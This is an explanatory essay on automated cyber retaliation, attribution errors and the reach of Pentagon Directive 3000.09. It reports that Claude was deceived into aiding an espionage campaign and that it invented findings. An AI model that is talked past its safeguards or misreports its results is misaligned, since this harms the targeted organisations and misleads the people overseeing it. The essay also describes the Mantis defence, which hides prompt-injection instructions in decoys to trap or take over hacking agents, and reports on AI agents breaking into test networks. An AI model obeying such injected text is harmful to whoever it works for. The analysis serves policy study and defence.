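# Autonomous Cyber Operations, Automated Retaliation and the Reach of Military Rules on Autonomy

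## Autonomous cyber operations and the meaning of automated retaliation

A cyber operation is an action in or through computer networks, such as stealing files, disabling a factory's control computers or throwing an intruder out of a system. In an autonomous cyber operation, software carries out some or all of the steps without a person approving each one. Much of this software is routine, such as a program that locks an account after too many wrong passwords. Software that reacts to an attack by reaching beyond the network it protects raises harder questions. A military can build a system that detects an intrusion and strikes back without a person's approval. The best-known example is MonsterMind, a programme that the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden described in 2014. Yet both the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons,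 excluded cyberspace capabilities (software, hardware or techniques for creating effects in or through computer networks).

### Defence, offence and other people's computers

In *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work of US cyber forces into three missions. The first is configuring, securing and running the Pentagon's own networks. Defensive operations protect those networks, or others the forces are ordered to defend, from active threats. Offensive operations "project power in and through foreign cyberspace" to support a commander's objectives or the nation's.

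These labels describe an operation's purpose rather than its location. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that defensive operations run both inside and outside the Pentagon's network. A team that breaks into a foreign server to stop an attack at its source is on a defensive mission, although the server's owner would have trouble distinguishing it from an offensive one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call attribution "crucial" for action outside the defended network that goes beyond authorised self-defence. Attribution means identifying the machine, the people and the state behind an operation, and a defender may identify one without the others.

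Identifying an attacker is hard largely because attackers work through other people's computers. Malware is software written to act against the interests of a computer's owner, by copying files, recording passwords or wiping a disk. A botnet is a group of infected computers that one operator controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. An attacker can pass traffic through a botnet, or through a single hijacked server, so that the victim sees only the address of the last machine in the chain. That machine is also located in some country, since, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff put it, "there is no stateless maneuver space" in cyberspace.

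Suppose that at three in the morning, the monitoring software on a military network detects someone copying files to a server in a hospital abroad. An intruder has taken over the server and is using it as a relay. The hospital has no part in the theft, but nothing in the software's data shows this. The software has the server's address, a log of the intruder's actions, and a partial match between the intruder's tools and those of a foreign intelligence service. The officer who could decide what to do is asleep. The software can block the connection, plant malware on the hospital server, or publish its information about the intruder.

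### Four kinds of automated response

An automated response is any action a system takes, without a person's approval, when it detects an attack. These responses fall into four kinds, which differ in how far they reach.

Blocking takes place inside the defender's own network. The software cuts a connection, disables a stolen account or isolates an infected computer. If the alarm was false, the block mostly harms the defender, perhaps by cutting a unit off from its supply records until someone restores the link.

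Deceiving or tracing the intruder goes a little further. The news site InsideSources lists several tools for this: honeypots, which are fake systems that lure intruders so defenders can study them; tarpits, which slow intruders down; false data; and beacons, which send an alert when someone opens the file or program that contains them. Most of these stay on the defender's network, but a beacon leaves it when a thief takes the file or program it is in.

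Acting on a third party's machine means entering a computer that belongs to neither the defender nor the attacker, for instance to watch the intruder, delete stolen copies or shut down a relay. The furthest-reaching responses damage or expose the supposed attacker, by disabling its computers or publishing its identity and the evidence for it. The supposed attacker may not be the real one. In the hospital case, software that aims malware at "the source of the attack" would hit the hospital.

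Practitioners often call much of this range "active defence", a term that has caused considerable confusion. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) traced it to the US military, where it described a proactive posture that could include pre-empting an attack. Some security specialists now use it for traps inside one's own network, while others use it as a euphemism for "hacking back", or breaking into the attacker's system in return. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security's *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a study of what private companies should be free to do, rejected that second usage. It placed active defence between passive defence and offence, and included sanctions and indictments as well as technical measures. A rule that permits or forbids "active defence" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which acts it covers.

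### Where retaliation begins

Automated retaliation is an automated response that imposes a cost on the supposed attacker or acts outside the defender's own network. Either condition is enough. "Cost" needs a narrow reading, since any competent defence costs an intruder something, if only a wasted night. The sensible reading counts the loss of something the intruder had before the attack, such as working computers, data or a reputation. Applied to the hospital case, the definition gives these results:

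| Response | What the software does | Where the effect falls | Retaliation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Cuts the connection to the hospital's address | Military network | No |
| Deceiving | Feeds the intruder harmless false files | Military network | No |
| Tracing with a beacon | Hides a beacon in the files | Any computer that opens them | Yes, by location |
| Acting on a third party's machine | Plants malware on the hospital server | Hospital | Yes, by location |
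| Damaging the supposed attacker | Disables computers further up the chain | The intruder, if the trace is right | Yes, by location and cost |
| Exposing the supposed attacker | Publishes the evidence and a suspected state | The suspect's reputation | Yes, by cost |

Beacons fit awkwardly under the term "automated retaliation". They break nothing, and many defenders would object to using the word "retaliation" for what amounts to a tracking device. In ordinary speech, they would have a point. The argument for a definition broad enough to include beacons is that a beacon causes activity on a computer whose owner and function nobody has checked, and a system allowed to do this without approval is already acting outside the defender's own network.

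Removing malware from a stranger's computer meets both conditions, even when it helps the owner. Suppose the software sends the hospital server a command that deletes the intruder's malware. If this works, the hospital is better off and only the intruder is worse off, having lost a relay. One could fairly call this a rescue, but it is still an act on someone else's computer without that person's consent. The hospital's risk also doesn't depend on the defender's motive, because the command changes a running machine. If the same machine holds the operating-theatre schedule, a botched removal could halt surgery. The benefit to the owner is a reason to judge the act more leniently than wiping a disk, and perhaps a reason for a rule to permit it.

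A decoy file that harms whoever steals it raises the opposite difficulty, because the defender never reaches outside its own network. The file sits there under a tempting name and wipes the disk of any outside computer that opens it. Its owner could argue that anyone who leaves the file alone is safe. Location doesn't clearly settle whether this is retaliation, since the defender acts at home and the code runs elsewhere. The harm is a clearer test. The file destroys something the thief already had, so this is retaliation. It also happens without human review, meaning a person's decision on a particular response before it takes effect. An officer may have approved the decoy months earlier, but that is pre-authorisation, which is approval in advance for a whole class of responses. The file may also harm someone other than the thief, such as a hospital technician who opens it to find out why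 it is on the server.

A decoy that contains only false blueprints is harder to classify. A thief who believes them loses money, and the defender might intend that. But the file by itself does nothing to anyone's computer, so it seems better to treat it as deception unless the defender designs the error to cause physical damage.

### Fixed rules, self-directed systems and the human role

None of these responses requires artificial intelligence. A fixed rule can trigger any of them. For example, a rule might cut the connection if a computer sends more than a certain volume of data to an unfamiliar address at night. A rule that sent malware to that address instead would be just as simple and far more dangerous. Its one advantage is that an engineer can read it beforehand and work out what it will do, though not whose computer will be at that address.

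Other systems choose their own steps. Given a goal, such as finding out where the files went and stopping the theft, they try something, look at the result and decide what to try next. A person who approves the goal has not approved the steps, because nobody has worked them out yet.

The degree of human control over a system is separate from how the system chooses its actions. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before acting. With a human on the loop, it acts while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts without anyone able to stop it. Only the first arrangement requires human approval before the system acts. The second may provide very little human review if the system finishes before its supervisor has read the alert. One system can also combine these arrangements, for example by blocking traffic on its own but waiting for an officer's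 approval before publishing anything.

US weapons policy draws a related distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous system engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The distinction depends on who selects the target, regardless of whether the software follows a fixed rule or reasons its way to a decision.

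### What AI agents can now do

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes in detail how agents were used in a real operation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had got Claude to take part by posing as employees of security firms running defensive tests.

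Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the final removal of data. No human was in the loop between those approvals. In one typical sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work. The spies could check such claims before acting on them, but a system that retaliates by itself would act on an invented finding as if it were true.

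Models have advanced quickly since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the time it takes this task length to double fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

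The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

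The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public should not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Stealth may also be a weakness. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion challenges, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. A range also measures only whether a model can get into a network. A model could pass every time and still be unable to tell a thief's server from a hospital's, which matters for automated retaliation.

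Attackers are already using such tools outside the laboratory. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, all of them exploiting familiar weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta unexpectedly got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed credentials. A military system ordered to trace stolen files and free to choose its own route could end up on a stranger's computer in much the same way.

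## How automated retaliation works and where it errs

An automated retaliation system detects an attack, judges its severity, attributes it, chooses a response, acts, and checks the effect. When people do this work, several of them share it over hours or weeks. Software can do it in seconds, but each step then relies on the previous step's output being correct, so an early mistake carries through to the end unless somebody has built in a check.

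### From the alarm to the strike

Detection software compares network activity either with patterns that identify known malware, called signatures, or with a record of normal traffic. Signatures seldom raise false alarms, but they miss anything new. Comparison with normal traffic catches some new attacks, but it also flags legitimate activity that is unusual, such as an accountant downloading a year of invoices on a Sunday. A badly documented overnight backup would look much like the theft in the hospital case.

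To judge how severe an intrusion is, the system needs to know what the intruder can reach and what the intruder intends to do there. A defender with an up-to-date inventory of its own machines can work out what is within reach, but the traffic doesn't show intent. An intruder who enters a power station's control network to copy documents behaves, for most of the operation, like one who plans to switch the power off. A designer can instead use something software can count, such as the volume of traffic. But then flooding a public website scores high even though it does little lasting harm, while changing a few lines in an ammunition database scores low even though it could do more.

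When analysts try to attribute an attack, the log usually shows only the last machine in the chain. To link that machine to people, they compare tools, working hours and reused servers. Linking those people to a state usually takes intelligence from outside the network, and international law has its own conditions for acting on that finding. Software can make the comparisons quickly, but it produces only a likelihood that two sets of tools share an author. Hacking groups steal, buy and copy one another's tools, so even a correct match may not identify who is using them today. A language model may also invent a match, as Claude invented findings in the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed.

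Choosing a response requires facts about the target, such as what it runs and who depends on it. Whoever writes the rule in advance does not have those facts. The choice also depends on what blocking has already achieved. If the software has just cut the connection, the theft has stopped, and any further action needs another justification, such as deleting the stolen copies or deterring the next attempt.

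The action itself can go wrong even when every earlier step was right, because code that runs cleanly on a test machine may crash one with a different version of the same software. Skilled human operators can make this mistake too. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Edward Snowden's account of how hackers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to break into a core router at a Syrian internet provider in 2012, accidentally disabled it and cut Syria off from the internet. Snowden heard the story from an intelligence officer, and some readers of Schneier's blog doubted that the loss of one router could have had that effect, but this kind of error is ordinary.

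Finally, the system has to determine whether the strike worked, and often the main evidence is that the attack has stopped. It may have stopped because the strike disabled the right computer, because the attacker moved to another relay, or because the attacker had already finished. If the software counts all of these as success, it will record a hit on an innocent machine as a correct decision, and engineers who later tune the system on those records will make it worse. When the attack continues, software that treats this as a failed strike may hit the same innocent machine again or, if the other side runs a similar system, contribute to escalation.

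### False alarms and wrong targets in figures

How much these errors matter depends heavily on how rare real attacks are. Suppose a network's software examines 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are real attacks. It detects 99 per cent of the attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.01 per cent of the harmless events. When an attack is real, it identifies the right party 80 per cent of the time. It strikes after every alarm.

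With ten attacks a day and a detection rate of 99 per cent, the system raises 9.9 true alarms a day. The other 999,990 events, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, produce about 100 false ones. Only 9 per cent of the roughly 110 alarms are therefore real. Attribution is correct for 80 per cent of those, so about 8 of the 110 strikes, or 7 per cent, hit the right party. The other 102 hit somebody who had nothing to do with an attack. The second column below shows the same network with a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

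| Invented daily figures | False alarms at 0.01% | False alarms at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| False alarms | 100 | 1 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 9% | 91% |
| Strikes on the right party | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Strikes on the wrong party | 102 | 3 |
| Share of strikes on the right party | 7% | 73% |

The first detector mistakes only one harmless event in ten thousand for an attack. That error rate may be tolerable in a system that only blocks connections, but it is far too high for one that strikes back. Improving the other steps barely helps, since even perfect attribution would raise the share of correct strikes only from 7 to 9 per cent. With the better detector, attribution becomes the main source of error. Two of the three remaining wrong strikes are responses to real attacks that the software attributed to the wrong party. Raising correct attribution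 from 80 to 95 per cent would now lift the share of correct strikes from 73 to 86 per cent.

No sensible commander would let software strike on every alarm. Requiring confirmation from a second sensor is one way to get close to the figures in the second column. Suppose the second sensor wrongly confirms one false alarm in a hundred and rightly confirms nine real attacks in ten. The share of correct strikes then rises to 72 per cent, but about one more attack a day goes unanswered. The two sensors have to be independent for this to work. If both flag the overnight backup as theft, the second will confirm the same false alarm every night. Restricting strikes to the most severe alarms works in the same way, provided that false alarms score lower than attacks.

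The share of strikes that hit the right party also depends on the number of real attacks. If only one arrives a day, that share is just 40 per cent even for the better detector. A system that performs well in a military exercise, where attacks arrive by the dozen, may do much worse on an ordinary day.

I would be least inclined to trust the 80 per cent.

It treats misattribution as random and equally likely for every attacker. An attacker who knows that a system strikes back can try to choose whom it strikes, and for that attacker the figure could be close to zero.

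### Borrowed machines and forged evidence

The simplest deception is spoofing, or putting a false return address on traffic. It works well for floods, where the attacker sends data and needs no reply, but poorly for theft, because the stolen files would go to the false address. A thief instead uses a relay that can receive the files, such as the hospital's server. The address in the log after a spoofed flood may therefore belong to a machine that took no part in the attack. If a thief used a relay, the logged machine did take part, but its owner is innocent.

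In February 1998, intruders broke into US military networks while American forces were gathering in the Persian Gulf for a confrontation with Iraq. Officials had to work out quickly whether they faced ordinary hackers or an Iraqi attack (Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). According to the National Security Archive, the intruders hid their origin by relaying their traffic through several machines, including one in the United Arab Emirates whose discovery caused concern at the highest levels of the Pentagon. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and an Israeli mentor.

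The evidence in that case was genuine, but software that combined the timing, the military targets and the address in the Gulf would have rated Iraq the likely source. Investigators had time to trace the connections further back, which a system built to respond in seconds would not.

In a false flag, the attacker goes further and plants evidence pointing to someone else. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer knocked out the Games' website and Wi-Fi and stopped spectators from printing tickets. Security companies soon found different traces pointing to North Korea, China and Russia. The most striking pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. One file had a header, a hidden record of the programming tools used to build it, that exactly matched the header of a Lazarus program.

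Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the code beneath it and found that they did not match. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over this and other attacks.

Software that scores the similarity between tools would probably have rated the forged header a near-perfect match. Anyone can now program a check for this trick, and software would apply it every time, which is a fair argument for automation. But somebody has to think of the check first. That took the analysts about a month in this case, and a forgery aimed at an automated system needs to hold up only until the system strikes.

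### A protest and a repairing worm

The Pentagon did strike back automatically at a protest later in 1998. The Electronic Disturbance Theater, a group of artists and activists who supported Mexico's Zapatista rebels, had built a tool called FloodNet. Anyone who opened the group's web page ran a small program that requested the Pentagon's public website every few seconds to try to overwhelm it. According to Government Executive's *DoD launches Internet counterattack* (1998), Pentagon specialists wrote software that recognised these requests and sent back a program that closed the visitor's browser. *Cyber-civil disobedience* (Schwartau, 1999) reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency ran the response, and that the group had announced the protest in advance, so the Pentagon could prepare.

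The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Susan Hansen, confirmed that the department had acted but would not say how. Another defence official confirmed the hostile program, according to Route Fifty's *DOD bites back at hackers preying on its Web servers* (1998). The program's effect on the protesters' computers is less certain. Ricardo Dominguez, a member of the group, said it crashed their browsers. Hansen said only that the browsers received a message that the group's server was unavailable.

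Attribution was unusually easy here. The protesters had announced themselves, their tool made recognisable requests, and the response went back along the connection that each browser had opened. The severity of the flood is more doubtful. Defence officials told Route Fifty that it had apparently had little impact, although the response may have been part of the reason. Staff had pre-authorised the response for everyone who sent such a request, and the software could not distinguish a committed protester from somebody who had opened the page out of curiosity.

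The Welchia worm is the best evidence of what can happen when software repairs strangers' computers uninvited, although it was not retaliation. A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. In August 2003, one called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows, and Welchia followed it through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw, and restarted the computer, according to a statement from the security company Symantec published by the New Zealand news site Scoop. Welchia also flooded networks with traffic as it spread, which kept administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

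Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the US Navy escaped Blaster because its antivirus software had the signature. Staff were still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia, which had no signature yet, brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill. Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on a security mailing list that the news should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* describes similar trouble at Air Canada and several other companies.

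In September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants went down worldwide. Its database held more than 12.8 million records, including the names of at least 78,000 suspected terrorists, according to CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System*. At first it was unclear which virus was to blame. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) identified it as Welchia and reported that the shutdown lasted nine hours. The department itself had cut the connection to its embassies while experts assessed the damage, so part of the disruption came from uncertainty about what the worm was doing.

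Welchia did not need to identify an attacker, and its repair was sound in principle. It failed at the last two steps, acting and checking the effect, because it kept spreading while the networks around it became congested. The congestion may have been an engineering fault that a slower worm with a stopping rule would have avoided. But that worm, like Welchia, would have overridden the Navy's decision to delay the patch. Earlier patches had caused problems, and the Navy wanted to test this one on its own systems first.

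### Japan's counter-virus and MonsterMind

The evidence for the next two systems is much thinner. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Govt working on defensive cyberweapon* (2012) reported that Japan's Defence Ministry had been developing a virus since 2008 that could trace a cyberattack to its source and disable it. The ministry had tested it in a closed network. *Japan developing cyber weapon* (2012) names Fujitsu as the contractor and puts the three-year project's cost at 179 million yen, then about $2.3 million. It adds that Japan would have to amend its laws before using the virus, because making one could be a crime. Virus Bulletin's *Tech firm to develop cyber weapon* (2012) reports that the virus could identify an attack's immediate source and all the "springboard" computers used in it, and that officials described its purpose as defensive.

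Many experts were sceptical, according to SpaceWar's *Virus could disable cyber attack source*, and they had good reason. A virus that traces an attack back through springboard computers presumably has to enter each one, so it would act on several third parties' machines before it reached anyone who had attacked Japan. A closed network is a poor place to test for this problem, because the testers own every machine and already know which one is the attacker's.

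The only source for MonsterMind is Snowden, who described it in an interview with the journalist James Bamford that Wired published in August 2014. According to the passage that Schneier quotes, the software would watch for traffic patterns that indicated a known or suspected foreign attack and stop the attack from entering the country. Programs had done this for decades, but MonsterMind was new in that it would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

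News outlets disagreed about whether MonsterMind existed. The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* reported that the NSA had developed it, while The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described it as planned. There is no public record of a strike, a target or an error rate. Snowden's account is reasonable evidence that people at the NSA worked on the idea, but it doesn't show how far they got.

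Snowden's objection to the design holds either way. He said that somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". A system that monitors traffic at a country's border is especially vulnerable to this deception because it relies on addresses and traffic patterns and has little of the other evidence that an investigator would collect from the victim's computers.

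### HACCS and other people's networks

The most detailed public design for software that enters strangers' machines is *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems* (HACCS), a completed programme against botnets run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Keromytis (2017), the programme's manager, told prospective bidders that the goal was to deny adversaries the use of "neutral gray systems and networks", meaning third parties' computers. Keromytis also cited Welchia as an earlier attempt at this kind of operation and called such operations "unreliable and unsafe".

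HACCS was to work in stages. Software would find networks that contained infected devices and work out what those devices were running. It would then use known flaws to insert an autonomous program, which would make its own way to the infected device and neutralise the botnet's malware. The owners would not have to take part or even know about the infection, since DARPA thought that asking them would be too slow. DARPA's call for proposals (2017) set these targets for three phases of 16 months each:

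| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of internet addresses surveyed | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Ways in through known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated networks for testing | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the inserted program's code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
| Rules of operation | No target | Formally specified | Formally verified |

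Several requirements address Welchia's failures. The rules of operation could exclude certain networks or devices. The inserted program had to shut down cleanly when it finished or found no botnet. The method of entry had to be safe even on a device that the software had misidentified. One bidder asked whether the networks included critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid. Keromytis replied that they did, and that the rules of operation would determine whether and how to act there. Another asked whether this would require authority for offensive operations. Keromytis said that question was outside the programme's technical scope.

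HACCS avoids the hardest part of attribution, because removing malware requires finding the infected machine, not the person who infected it. False alarms remain a problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one network in a hundred is infected and that the software classifies both infected and clean networks correctly 95 per cent of the time. Only about 16 per cent of the networks it flags would be infected, so the program would enter roughly five clean networks for every infected one. It would leave a clean network after finding no botnet, which limits the harm, but it would already have broken in.

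Verification can show that a program obeys its rules, but it does not ensure that the program identifies devices correctly. If the software mistakes a hospital's equipment for a home router, it will obey the rules for home routers. The percentages are goals, and the programme's completion does not show that the contractors met them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* reports a $7.9 million contract for one of at least three companies. According to Janes (2020), DARPA's acting director, Peter Highnam, told reporters that year that the speed of cyber operations had made AI necessary. The article presents HACCS as a focus of DARPA's work in this area.

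### Mantis and attackers that read

Defenders have a new way to strike back when the attacker is an AI agent. The agent reads whatever the target computer sends in reply and uses it to plan its next step. This leaves it open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had written them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduces Mantis, a defence that exploits this weakness.

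Mantis sets up decoys beside a computer's real services, such as a file server that admits anyone or a login page with an obvious flaw. When an agent gets into a decoy, Mantis adds a message to the reply, invisible to a person at a screen, telling the agent that it has nearly succeeded and giving it a next step. In one version, that step leads into a tarpit, an endless tree of fake folders with tempting names. In the other, the agent runs a program that gives the defender control of the machine the agent is running on. The tarpit stays on the defender's network, but taking control of the agent's machine is automated retaliation by any reading.

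Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis on three publicly available hacking agents, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents attacked three practice machines, ten times in each set-up. Without Mantis, they usually broke in nine or ten times out of ten. With it, they succeeded in under 3 per cent of runs, and the tarpit or takeover worked in about 95 per cent. Most of Mantis's failures occurred when an agent could not get into the decoy and turned to a real service instead.

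All three practice machines were in the "very-easy" class. The team chose them because an agent has less need to attack a decoy when the real target is easy, which makes the defender's job harder. Tougher machines would also have stopped many of these agents without Mantis. The choice is reasonable, but it means the results come from agents that struggled with anything beyond easy machines. The models that broke into the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range are far more capable and may be more suspicious of a server that congratulates them.

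Mantis treats entry into a decoy as proof of hostile intent, which should produce fewer false alarms than reacting to odd traffic. The evidence is stronger for the login page, which takes a deliberate attack to get past, than for the file server, which openly offers anonymous login. A hired security tester or somebody's AI assistant looking for a document could log in to the file server and set off the response. The file server was also the more effective decoy, so a defender who relied only on the login page to get better evidence would have a weaker defence.

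Mantis does not attempt attribution. It responds to whatever machine the agent is running on, so a spoofed address does not protect the attacker. Relays are still a problem, because if the intruder has installed the agent on the hospital's server, Mantis gives the defender control of that server. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that a person could take over at that point, but the break-in would already have happened. They acknowledge the legal and ethical concerns about hacking back, and ran their experiments in isolated environments. They also note that a careful attacker can seal off the agent's machine so that the defender gains little by taking it over.

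The approach works only while models remain open to prompt injection, and in 2026 they still were. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a separate program that checked the model's output before release prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also found the problem unsolved, although an existing attack succeeded in only 2 of 80 test scenarios. Research on using this weakness against attackers has continued, including in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which cites the Mantis study.

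These results are only partly encouraging for a defence like Mantis. The attacker in the 20,000-attack study adapted over hundreds of rounds, whereas Mantis gets a few chances with messages its designers wrote in advance, against a model they cannot identify. An intruder could also use the defence that worked, and have an ordinary program check each command before the agent runs it. Careless intruders would not take this precaution, so Mantis would probably catch them more often than the state hackers who worry a military most.

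## What the Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers and excludes

A weapon that acts without a person's approval can hit the wrong party or fail to stop, whether it fires missiles or sends malware. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, to reduce such errors. It issued the first version in 2012 and the latest known version in 2023. The directive is an internal order that binds the whole US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. It does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out. But the NSA is part of the department, so the directive would not exclude a system like MonsterMind merely because the NSA ran it.

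### Human judgment and testing

Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not fix a level. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper from 2018 that called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Commanders can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to control it manually.

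An officer who knows how an air-defence battery behaves, and switches it on for one night to guard one base, has made a judgment about force even though the battery fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. By the same reasoning, an officer could switch on software that strikes back at intruders if the officer had a good idea of what it would hit, but the officer in the hospital case would not.

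The department must test these weapons in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. Operators need controls they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If the weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly.

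The 2023 revision tightened some requirements and loosened others. *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre, 2023) is an annotated copy of the new text by the person who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. Scharre notes that the limit on geographic area was new, and that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the revision also replaced the 2012 requirement that testing "ensure" weapons behaved as intended with one for "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls softer.

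Several of these rules would be useful for automated retaliation. A worm like Welchia, which kept spreading through congested networks, could hardly have met the requirement to stay within an intended area. The directive also lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so a tester would have good reason to try forged evidence like the header in Olympic Destroyer. But the directive aims only to reduce unintended engagements (force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target) to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so it would not settle whether a system that hit the right party 73 per cent of the time, like the better detector in the invented example, was good enough to use.

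### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapon systems also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding, when the weapon becomes available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering for development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for fielding. Formal development begins fairly late in the design process, so a research programme like HACCS could presumably produce a prototype without this approval.

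The officials must verify a list of conditions at each of the two reviews. The 2012 text had 11 conditions in total, and the 2023 text has 14. One addition, which matters a great deal for retaliation, requires the weapon's design and intended use to account for "risks to non-targets". In the hospital server case, designers would have to explain what happens when the machine that sent the attack belongs to somebody innocent. The other additions require any AI in the weapon to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. A weapon also needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

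Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still meet the standards for testing and human judgment. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator has chosen their targets. The exemption also covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, and autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. Non-kinetic force works without physical impact, as when a transmitter jams a radar.

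Pre-authorisation does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. In the 2023 glossary, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An order to strike any computer that attacks a network also identifies only a general class, so software that carried it out would be choosing its own targets, even if a senior officer had approved the order in advance. But an order to disable 12 listed servers would leave the choice with the operator.

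The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. Under the 2012 text, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 text drops that express limit, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews of all these weapons. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The secretary must also report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a law for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

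The public learns much less about the review. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote that no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through it. He treats this as evidence of how demanding the process is, but it might equally be that the exemptions covered everything the services wanted to build. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review or would go through it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict the review is in practice.

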